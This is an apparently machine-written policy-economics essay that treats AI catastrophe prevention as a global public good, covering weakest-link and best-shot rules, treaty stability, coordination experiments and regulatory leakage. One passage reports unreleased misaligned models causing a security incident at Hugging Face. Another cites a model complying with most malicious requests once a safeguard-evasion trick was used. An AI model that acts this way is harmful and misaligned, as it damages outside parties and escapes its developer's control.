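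Differences between countries can help under the best-shot rule. If protection costs 5, three countries that would each gain 3 do nothing, but one country that would gain 6 acts alone and protects the others. Payments can help here too, though they go to the likely provider instead of the laggard. Cornes and Hartley gave an example with two players who each have an income of 8, and whose welfare is their remaining income multiplied by the protection they receive. If the first player provides the good, it spends 4 and has a welfare of 16, while the second has 32. If the first player instead gives 4 of its income to the second before either decides, the second is rich enough that it will provide 6 units itself. This settles who provides the good and raises their welfare to 24 and 36.

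### Treaties for weakest-link goods

Caparrós and Finus asked which treaties would last if protection depends on the country that makes the least effort. In their model, each country first decides whether to join. Members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

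If the countries are identical, a treaty changes nothing, because each already wants the level of protection that is best for the group. If they differ and can't pay one another, no treaty that raises protection is stable, because it would have to include the country that wants the least protection, and that country does better outside the treaty. If they can pay one another, there is always at least one stable treaty that raises both protection and their total welfare.

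If efforts add up, countries outside a treaty cut back when its members do more. In the summation model that Caparrós and Finus used for comparison, this leakage offsets only part of the members' extra effort, so total protection still rises. Under the weakest-link rule, outsiders have no reason to cut back, and they raise their own effort to match the members' as long as the new level isn't higher than they would like.

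They also found a "paradox of cooperation", a term they take from the economist Scott Barrett. Payments hold a treaty together most easily when the countries that prefer low levels of protection are all alike and one other country wants much more protection and can pay them. But the treaty then achieves relatively little. It would achieve the most when one country lags far behind the rest, which is also when it is hardest to hold together.

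A numerical version of their model shows why. Suppose an effort of q costs a country q²/2, and each country gains a fixed amount from every unit of protection. Each country then prefers a level of effort equal to its gain per unit, and a treaty among all three sets effort at their average gain per unit. The last column shows how much remains after each member receives what it could get by leaving. If that figure is negative, no set of payments can keep all three in the treaty.

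| Gain per unit for each country | Protection without a treaty | Protection with all three in a treaty | Joint gain from the treaty | Amount left after paying members to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 6 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, 5 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.75 |

The treaty in the second row fails because either of the two countries that want it most can leave and let the other pay the laggard. The remaining pair would still agree on a level of 3.5, and the country that left would benefit from that level without paying anyone. The free-rider problem therefore returns, now over who pays the laggard.

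This example also makes the paradox look less serious. A treaty between the laggard and just one of the keener countries is stable and brings a joint gain of 5.6 out of a possible 6. Caparrós and Finus compare treaties with the same members, but a smaller treaty can sometimes get most of the benefit if one country is willing to pay while another does not.

Caparrós and Finus assume that countries always coordinate on the highest level of effort they would all accept. Experiments can test whether real people do this.

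### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules on pairs of players. When the second player chose after seeing the first player's contribution, the results strongly confirmed the researchers' predictions. Taking turns removes most of the doubt about what the other player will do. The first player can contribute under the weakest-link rule, knowing that the second will gain by matching, or contribute nothing under the best-shot rule and leave the job to the second. When both players chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

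Larger groups did much worse in an experiment reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round, the students learned the group's lowest effort and played again.

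Participants' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. The researchers then made effort free. In the next round, 84% chose the highest effort, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the researchers brought the cost back, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though nearly all had just been choosing the highest.

Pairs behaved very differently under the same payoffs. When two students stayed together for the whole game, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. The choices of students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

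Crawford attributed the collapse in large groups to uncertainty about what others would do. The students' interests did not conflict, since all of them had the same interest in choosing 7. But a student who expects each of the others to choose either 1 or 7 does better on average by choosing 7 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, the partner only has to be more likely than not to choose 7, while in a group of 15, each of the other 14 has to be about 95% likely to choose it.

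The fixed pairs are in one way the better comparison, because only two countries are close to the AI frontier. But unlike governments, the pairs learned the result after every round, and a mistake cost them only a few cents. A government that discovers years later that its rival ignored a safety rule has far fewer chances to build trust.

In their survey *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report that other researchers have repeated the collapse with groups of 6 to 14, but conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Players do better when effort costs less, when full cooperation pays more, and when they have more rounds in which to experiment. In a related two-player game, letting both players send messages before choosing eliminated the failures, but many remained when only one player could send them. Governments can change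 some of these conditions, for example by talking to each other.

*Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) compared the three rules in one experiment and tested a way of punishing the lowest contributor. The researchers put 272 economics students into teams of four for ten rounds, followed by a surprise second set of ten. Each student received some money and decided how much of it to put into a team project. Every member then received twice the team's average, lowest or highest contribution, depending on the rule. In some teams, the lowest contributor got nothing from the project, unless all four had contributed the same amount. In others, the remaining members also divided the excluded person's share. The table shows the average contribution as a percentage of the money each student had.

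| Contribution that counted | No exclusion | Lowest contributor excluded | Lowest contributor excluded and share divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31% | 88% | 97% |
| Lowest | 22% | 44% | 77% |
| Highest | 35% | 99% | 94% |

Without exclusion, the weakest-link teams contributed least. They earned 52% of the maximum possible, and would have earned 50% by contributing nothing. Teams under the average rule earned 65%, even though every member had an incentive to free ride. People who say that weakest-link goods do worst may therefore be right, but they are mistaken if they blame free riding rather than a failure to coordinate. The cause matters because a promise that each side believes is enough to solve a coordination problem, whereas a free rider still gains by breaking a promise.

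Exclusion alone had little effect on the weakest-link teams. After the first round, excluded players raised their contributions from about 13 units to 38, out of roughly 50, but players who had not been excluded cut theirs from 37 to 27. They had contributed a lot, and their return still depended on the lowest contribution. Some cut so sharply that they became the new weakest link, and the teams never recovered. Also dividing up the excluded player's share rewarded high contributors for staying high, and most of them did.

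Under the highest-contribution rule, exclusion led to a lot of waste. One full contribution was enough, but nearly everyone made one to avoid coming last. Average earnings fell from about 2.2 times the starting money to about 2.0.

Governments couldn't copy this punishment directly, because nobody can exclude a country from protection against a global catastrophe. They would have to withhold something else the laggard wants, such as trade or advanced chips.

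## Which kind of public good AI catastrophe prevention is

AI catastrophe prevention includes several activities, and countries' efforts combine differently in each. The table lists five of them, with the closest aggregation rule for each and what one country can achieve alone.

| Part of prevention | Closest aggregation rule | What one country can achieve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint by developers able to cause a catastrophe | Nearly summation if their accidents are independent, weakest-link if the accidents have a shared cause | It can remove the risk that is particular to its own developers |
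| Published alignment research | Best-shot for making a discovery | It can make the discovery for everyone, but can't make others use it |
| Safeguards on openly released models | Weakest-link among models capable of serious harm | Little, if similar models are available elsewhere |
| Defences against AI-enabled pandemics | Best-shot for designing vaccines, weaker-link for detecting outbreaks | It can design a vaccine, but can't watch for outbreaks everywhere |
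| Defences against cyberattack | Best-shot for repairs to shared software, otherwise mostly a national good | It can protect its own networks |

### Two earlier classifications

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorted global public goods into five categories. The first three, single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, correspond to Hirshleifer's best-shot, weakest-link and summation rules. The fourth is mutual restraint, where countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. The fifth is coordination, where countries all do the same thing, such as adopting one standard for oil tankers.

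Public goods that require mutual restraint differ in how countries' decisions combine. Each country that stops testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere reduces the world's fallout, so these efforts add up. A taboo on using nuclear weapons might collapse after a single violation, which is closer to the weakest-link rule.

The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's categories to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. It placed the technical problems of controlling such a system under single best efforts, alongside asteroid defence, and thought governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve them if they weren't racing one another. It placed the problem of stopping one country from capturing AI's benefits for itself under mutual restraint, and suggested a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons, perhaps backed by a treaty. Companies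 rather than governments build frontier AI in late 2026, but the distinction is still useful because one government can fund a discovery, whereas restraint requires every country with capable developers to take part.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) is a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. It argues that markets undersupply AI safety, as they do other public goods, and identifies public goods at three levels: technical tools such as tests and safety protocols, scientific knowledge, and institutions such as procedures for responding to incidents.

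Blomquist and colleagues also match parts of AI safety to three aggregation rules. Common standards for assessing safety need contributions from many countries, partly so that developers can't escape them by moving. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Best-shot goods include breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

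They are less sure that "global public good" is a helpful label. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and governments that control frontier AI. Companies might invest less in safety research if they expected to have to share the results. Developing countries might suspect that safety requirements would slow their access to AI, just as many feared that emissions limits would slow their industrialisation. The report therefore offers a research agenda instead of recommending specific policies.

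The worry about accountability is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't count against the economic classification. Asteroid defence is a global public good even though very few countries could provide it. A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise found that people in nearly every sector were vulnerable to AI risks, while for most risks the experts assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

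### Restraint by developers

A developer shows restraint when it tests a model before using it, holds the model back, or develops the next one more slowly. According to an introduction to AI governance by AI Safety Fundamentals, a single organisation's failure to show restraint may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

In smaller incidents, an AI developer's models have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

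If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, restraint may seem to be a weakest-link good. That doesn't follow. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe in some period, and suppose that accidents are independent, so that an accident at one developer makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if every developer avoids a catastrophe:

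Chance of no catastrophe = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose two countries each have one developer with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If one country halves its risk to 5%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, and the total risk falls to 14.5%. Under a strict minimum rule, the same effort would achieve nothing, because the other country's risk would still be 10%.

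In general, the total risk falls by the country's own reduction multiplied by the chance that the other country doesn't cause a catastrophe anyway. The table shows how much halving a 10% risk lowers the total risk with different kinds of rivals, assuming the rival's risk doesn't rise in response.

| Risk from the other country | Total risk before | Total risk after | Reduction in percentage points |
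|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 5.95% | 4.95 |
| 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 91% | 90.5% | 0.5 |

Unless its rivals are extremely dangerous, a country that reduces the risk from its own developers lowers the total risk by nearly as much. In the earlier example, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points was worth $4.4 trillion to Americans. If developers elsewhere posed an independent 10% risk, an American rule that cut the risk from American developers by 0.1 points would lower the total by 0.09 points, which is worth almost $4 trillion. Someone who thinks rivals make one country's restraint pointless therefore has to believe that the rivals are almost certain to cause a catastrophe, that the rule makes them more dangerous, or that accidents aren't independent.

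The product formula does have a slight weaker-link quality, because each country's restraint reduces the total risk a little more when the other is also careful. If both countries halve their risk, the total falls to 9.75%, with the first country's effort removing 4.5 percentage points and the second's removing 4.75.

### Accidents with a shared cause

Developers' accidents may not be independent. If two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but always for the same reason and at the same time, the total risk is 10% rather than 19%. Halving the risk from one of them then leaves the total at 10%, as under the minimum rule.

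Conitzer (2026) illustrates this in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* with two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one neighbour's candles are enough to burn down the whole house. A second set of candles adds no danger, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles may as well enjoy some too.

He compares this with two players who are deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each gains 1 by starting, and a single process does expected damage of 1.5 to both players. If the damage adds up, a player always loses more than it gains by starting, so neither should start. If a second process adds no damage, the best choice depends on what the other player does. If the other player has started, a player loses 1.5 by holding back and only 0.5 by joining in. If the other player holds back, a player gets 0 by doing the same and loses 0.5 by starting.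 The players can therefore get stuck in the worse equilibrium, where both start, as in the weakest-link games described earlier. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between these two extremes.

An intermediate case shows that the kind of risk a country removes matters as well as the amount. Suppose there is a 5% chance that every developer's safety method has the same fatal flaw, which would lead to a catastrophe in either of two countries, A and B. Each country's developers also pose a 5% risk from their own carelessness. All three risks are independent.

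| What country A does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| Removes the separate risk from its own developers | 9.8% |
| Fixes the shared flaw in its own systems only | 14.3% |
| Fixes the shared flaw and B adopts the fix | 9.8% |

Rules against careless testing or poor security would therefore help even if B did nothing, but a fix for the shared flaw helps only if B also adopts it, so A has a strong reason to share it freely.

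Some evidence suggests that developers share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might make them fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical and concerned techniques rather than companies, but many developers use the same techniques. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, lists dangers that could affect many developers at once, including attacks on training data and flaws in software protocols that almost all of them use.

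Correlated failures have a different effect within a single developer. Dung and Mai imagine a system with ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where an accident happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%. A common flaw can therefore make each developer much more dangerous, even as it reduces how much a second developer adds to the total risk.

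The danger may also depend only on the most capable system in the world. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. The risk is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, and grows as that firm moves further above it. If restraint means keeping capability low, prevention is a weakest-link good, because the less restrained firm determines the risk for both. The less capable firm can't lower the current risk by slowing down.

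The leader can lower it, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose the safety threshold rises half as fast as a firm developing at full speed advances, and the leader is six months ahead of its rival and twelve months of full-speed development above the threshold. If the leader pauses until the rival catches up, the distance above the threshold shrinks to nine months. If it keeps developing at full speed for those six months, the distance grows to fifteen. Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for companies but think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If it does, an American pause would provide roughly as much time as the American lead.

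### Published alignment research

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses "alignment" to mean the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Discovering an alignment method is close to a best-shot good, like finding a cure for a disease, so a single country could pay for the research and protect the world.

But the method protects people only where developers use it. Using it may take time or make a model perform worse, which Dung and Mai call a safety tax. If this tax is small, the method might spread without any law. Otherwise, each country faces the same decision about restraint as before, although the discovery may have reduced how much it would give up by choosing restraint.

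Safety knowledge is non-rival, but it can be excludable, because a company can keep a method secret and a government can restrict its export. Blomquist and colleagues recognise this, but expect intellectual property to restrict safety advances only temporarily, because AI researchers have traditionally published early and shared their code. That tradition protects less against secrecy when the method also gives its owner a commercial or military advantage.

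A company can keep secret the method it uses to stop its system from escaping human control, but the resulting safety is much harder to withhold because it also protects competitors and foreigners. The lower risk of catastrophe is therefore a public good, even though the method is excludable.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that companies and governments have a selfish reason to share certain safety information even with competitors, because a few prominent accidents anywhere could create enough unease to keep everyone from benefiting from AI. This argument is most convincing for information that prevents accidents without improving a competitor's product.

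Much alignment work also improves the product. Guest and colleagues point out that developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, both to make models refuse harmful requests and to make them better at summarising text. More useful models earn more money, which can pay for more capable successors. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement the "safety-capability paradox". If a published method makes rivals' systems a little safer but speeds up the arrival of much more dangerous ones, publishing it could raise the total risk.

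Some safety work carries much less of this danger. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which research could reveal national secrets or help a rival develop dangerous capabilities. Tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons, for example, may draw on sensitive information. The researchers found that shared protocols and methods for verifying what AI developers are doing may be better suited to cooperation.

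One historical example is a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for these devices with the Soviet Union because both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

Another option is to share a risky finding only with people working on safeguards. Guest and colleagues suggest this for some discoveries, but note that it makes research harder to check and build on. Restricted sharing also makes the knowledge a club good, which is non-rival but excludable.

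### Safeguards on openly released models

The minimum rule fits deliberate misuse better than accidents, because an attacker can choose where to go. The economist Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rule with a city wall of varying height. The wall works like the dykes around Anarchia, except that an enemy can look for the lowest point.

Suppose three equally capable open-weight models are available, and an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards is 20% for the first, 50% for the second and 90% for the third. An attacker who knows the third is easiest will succeed 90% of the time, even if the first model's developer perfects its safeguards. Better safeguards on one model still help against attackers who are badly informed or in a hurry. If they chose at random, they would succeed 53% of the time, and perfect safeguards on the first model would lower this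 to 47%.

Releasing a model openly makes the problem worse because anyone can run a copy without the developer seeing and try to remove its safeguards. Guest and colleagues recommend limits on openly releasing the most powerful models for this reason. The developer also has no practical way to recall every copy once people have downloaded the model.

A model can be the weakest link only if it can do serious harm. An old model with no safeguards may not be capable enough to help with a biological weapon. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which limits what an American rule on open release could achieve alone. The rule would do more if an American company were about to release a model with a dangerous ability that no other open model had, because it would keep that ability from attackers until another developer released a model that matched it.

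### Defences against AI-enabled pandemics

A country can also reduce the harm from AI without controlling any AI system, by making the world better at stopping engineered diseases. In the table that AI Impacts reproduces from Barrett's book, suppressing an outbreak at its source is a single best effort, while eradicating a disease and preventing new ones from emerging depend on the weakest link. AI-enabled pandemics involve both kinds of task.

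Designing a vaccine is best-shot, because a design that works in one country works in the others. Doses differ because two people can't use the same one, and a government can give its own citizens priority. The same is true of masks and other protective equipment. A country that stockpiles them keeps most of the benefit, although it also helps others by spreading less disease.

Detection is a weaker-link good. A pathogen that first appears where nobody is monitoring has more time to spread unnoticed, but monitoring elsewhere can still catch it when it crosses a border.

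Preventing an attacker from obtaining a pathogen is closer to a pure weakest-link good. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, but an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check. As with other weakest-link goods, wealthy countries have a reason to pay for checks in countries that lack the money or interest to provide them.

### Defences against cyberattack

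Cyber-defence is the least global of the five parts. When a hospital secures its own network, most of the benefit goes to the hospital and its patients. Likewise, when a government protects its country's power grid, much of the benefit stays in the country, so the country's share of the benefit can be far above its share of world population.

Repairs to software used worldwide are an exception. They are a best-shot good because one team can find and fix a flaw for everyone. Each organisation still has to install the repair, though, and one that doesn't can give attackers a way into other organisations' connected networks.

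Varian shows that adding participants can make such systems more or less reliable. Suppose everyone values reliability equally, but some find effort harder than others. Under summation, reliability depends on the person who finds effort easiest, so it tends to improve as more people join. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends on the person who finds effort hardest, so it tends to get worse. Connecting more organisations to a network can therefore make it less secure even if existing members stay as careful as before.

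Varian also models a contest between one defender and one attacker. The system's reliability depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side weighs the cost of its effort against what it stands to gain. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its stake than the attacker's, the defender makes just enough effort to deter the attacker. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks continue. AI can shift this balance in either direction, since it can lower the cost of finding flaws for both sides.

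A country with the advantage can deter attacks on its own networks whatever other governments do. But some attackers may turn to less protected targets abroad. The country would then gain more than the world as a whole, so its benefit share would be greater than one.

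## The leakage objection stated premise by premise

Better defences in one country can push attackers towards another, and catastrophe rules may push danger abroad in a similar way. Regulatory leakage is a rise in risk from other countries that one country's rule causes. Critics of unilateral rules argue that leakage would cancel whatever the rules achieve. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

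1. The rule slows the developers that have to obey it.
2. Rival developers in other countries do not slow down.
3. The rivals fill the gap, so the AI that the regulated developers would have built appears abroad instead.
4. That AI is at least as dangerous as the AI it replaces.
5. The rule therefore buys no safety, and it costs the country power.

If every premise is fully true, the rule achieves nothing. But the premises can be partly true. A rule could slow a developer by two weeks or two years, and rivals could build a tenth of what the developer would have built, or all of it. The rule adds no safety only if rivals fill nearly all of that gap or their AI is much more dangerous, so it is not enough to show that they would fill some of it.

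Rivals that carry on as before don't replace the development a rule restricts either. Suppose a Chinese company will release a dangerous model in March whatever the United States does, and an American rule delays a similar American model from January to June. The Chinese company is now first, but its model arrives no earlier and is no more dangerous than it would have been without the rule. The rule raises the risk from China only if it changes something there, for example if the Chinese company wins customers from its delayed American rival and spends the extra revenue on compute.

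Rivals might slow down along with the regulated developers. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies distil closed American models, which means they train their own models on the American models' answers (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). If Chinese progress depends on this, a pause in American releases would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. The newsletter post *America First* raises this possibility but calls it speculation, and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models.

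The premise about danger has some support. According to the website gu-log (2026), an essay by Anthropic on competition with China cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But compliance rates are an incomplete measure of danger. A model that answers every question about making a pathogen does little harm if its answers are poor, and the test didn't measure the chance that developers lose control of a system.

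### Relocation, overtaking and futility

People often run together three versions of the objection, which need different evidence and call for different remedies.

Relocation is the form of leakage in which regulated companies, staff or data centres move abroad. The same people may then build the same system in a country without the rule. A critic who expects this has to show that developers can move and that the rule costs them more than moving would.

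In overtaking, no work moves abroad, but foreign rivals catch up with or pass the regulated developers because the regulated developers are slower. Customers and investors may switch to the rivals, who can then afford to develop faster. A law that stopped companies from leaving would not prevent this. The danger also depends on the rivals' own safety practices, whereas a company that relocates may keep its old ones.

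Futility is the claim that the harm will happen anyway. Unlike leakage, it can be true even if the rule changes nothing abroad. As the earlier two-country example showed, if a rival is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, a rule at home achieves very little even with no leakage. The remedy then is to do something about the rival, because weakening the rule at home would save money but make nobody safer.

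The futility and overtaking claims are hard to hold together. If rivals are almost certain to cause a catastrophe whatever happens, a rule at home can't make them much more dangerous. If it could, their risk must have been well below certainty, so reducing the risk at home is worth something too.

The futility argument also tends to ignore the value of time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. The delay may then prevent the harm entirely, provided that careless rivals also adopt the findings.

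### Who has made the objection

Vice President JD Vance gave an early version of the argument at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he said nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani's *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025) reports his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him calling the United States the leader in AI and saying that the administration "plans to keep it that way".

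Later that year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also appealed to the race with China. Tech Policy Press reported that a House committee had approved the ban. Its leading supporter in the Senate was Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation on 28 June 2025 that losing the race would give China "the dominant economic position for the next generation". Adam Thierer told a House committee that European and state rules would together undercut American efforts to stay ahead. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, as saying that a patchwork of state laws would "strangle innovation".

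The ban failed, but in September 2025 Cruz proposed a framework for AI policy that would also have limited state rules (Roll Call, 2025). When he promoted it, he came closer to arguing that regulation is futile. "AI is coming whether you like it or not," he said, so the question was which nation would win the race (Senate Commerce Committee, *We Must Do Both*).

The argument became much more prominent in September 2026, after Amodei proposed three steps for pacing frontier AI development. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The next day, 13 September, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need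 to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and that he thought winning would help to address the risks.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on the same day that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later, he said that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

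Bessent had been making a similar case since at least June, when he said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

These officials warned about being overtaken and losing power, and they mainly opposed a slowdown or moratorium, not every rule. Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails", and Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create. Supporters of the 2025 ban went much further. They proposed to stop states from making rules aimed solely at AI, including disclosure laws like SB 53, which California passed three months after Cruz's June interview.

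Johnson's position also has an internal problem. He said companies should slow down if they want to, but the government must not make them. A voluntary slowdown would give Chinese developers the same opening as a compulsory one of the same length, so if the leakage objection rules out a pacing law, it also rules out a voluntary slowdown on the same scale.

Some people who want to slow down share the worry. Qi reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Amodei called the possibility that China and other adversaries might not slow down the "toughest dilemma" of his proposal. In the same article, the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it continues. He saw the American proposals as an attempt to stop Chinese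 companies from catching up.

The rivalry has not prevented all cooperation. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

### How much leakage cancels the gain

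The leakage rate is the rise in risk abroad divided by the fall in risk at home that the rule achieves. Suppose a rule removes D units of activity from the country, such as months of frontier development, and each unit carries a risk of h. The risk at home falls by D × h. If a share s of this activity reappears abroad, where each unit carries a risk of f, the risk abroad rises by s × D × f. Dividing the rise by the fall gives:

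Leakage rate = (s × D × f) / (D × h) = s × (f / h)

The leakage rate is therefore the share of displaced activity that reappears abroad, multiplied by how dangerous each unit of activity is abroad relative to at home. If 14% reappears and is three times as dangerous, the rate is 42%, and the rule keeps 58% of its effect. If 50% reappears and is twice as dangerous, the rate is 100%, and the increase in danger abroad cancels the reduction at home. If foreign developers are as careful as domestic ones, the rate reaches 100% only when all of the activity reappears.

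Adding and subtracting risks like this is accurate when they are small. For larger risks, the product formula from the earlier two-country example is more exact. Each country began with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 19%, and one country then cut its own risk to 5%. Let q be the rival's risk afterwards. The total is unchanged only if:

0.95 × (1 − q) = 0.9 × 0.9

This gives q = 14.7%, so the rival's risk has to rise by almost half before the rule stops helping. With a leakage rate of 42%, the rival's risk rises by 2.1 percentage points to 12.1%, and the total risk falls to 16.5%, compared with 14.5% without leakage.

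The break-even point depends on how dangerous the rival was to begin with. The table shows the break-even point for the same cut in risk at home, from 10% to 5%.

| Rival's risk before the rule | Rival's risk at which the gain disappears | Leakage rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2% | 104% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 95% |
| 50% | 52.6% | 53% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 11% |

If the rival is very dangerous, the rule achieves little even without leakage, so a small amount of leakage would cancel that benefit. A critic who thinks Chinese developers are about as safe as American ones can conclude that the rule adds no safety only if leakage is almost complete.

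So far the calculation assumes that a rule lowers risk only by removing activity from the country. Many rules also make the remaining activity safer, and rivals can't undo that gain by taking over displaced work. Suppose American developers do 100 units of work, each carrying 0.1 percentage points of risk, for a total of 10%. A testing law drives away 10 units and makes the other 90 safer, lowering their combined risk from 9 points to 5. If half of the displaced work reappears abroad at twice the risk per unit, the risk there rises by 1 point.

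Looking only at the displaced work, the leakage rate is 100%. For the law as a whole it is 20%, because the risk at home fell by 5 points and the risk abroad rose by 1. The fuller formula has one more term:

Leakage rate = m × s × (f / h)

In this example, m, the share of the fall in home risk that comes from displaced activity, is one fifth. If a rule mainly makes work safer, m is low, so the rule can still reduce total risk even if rivals take over all the work it drives away. If a rule works only by stopping or delaying development, m is one.

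### The cost in national power

Even a rule with no leakage could leave a country worse off if it lost economic or military strength. That loss belongs in the national cost-benefit test as a separate item:

Net national benefit = b × (1 − L) − c − p

In this formula, b is what the lower risk at home is worth to the country's citizens, L is the leakage rate, c is the direct cost of the rule, and p is the expected cost of lost power. The formula treats risks as small enough to add.

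In the earlier example, lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points was worth $4.4 trillion to Americans. With 10% leakage, about $4 trillion of that benefit remains. Suppose the rule directly costs $0.5 trillion, and Americans would pay $50 trillion, or roughly $150,000 each, to avoid a lasting Chinese lead in AI. If the rule makes such a lead 8 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of lost power is $4 trillion. The total cost is then $4.5 trillion, which exceeds the benefit with 10% leakage and slightly exceeds it even with none. With 10% leakage, the rule breaks even if it makes a lasting Chinese lead about 7 percentage points more likely.

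The loss of American power makes the public-good problem worse. If all lives count equally, the United States gets only about 4% of the safety benefit, but it bears the whole loss of power. Some of that power goes to China, and that shift is a loss to the world only if Chinese leadership would be worse for people in general, as Cruz and Amodei both believe.

The loss is very difficult to quantify. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too.

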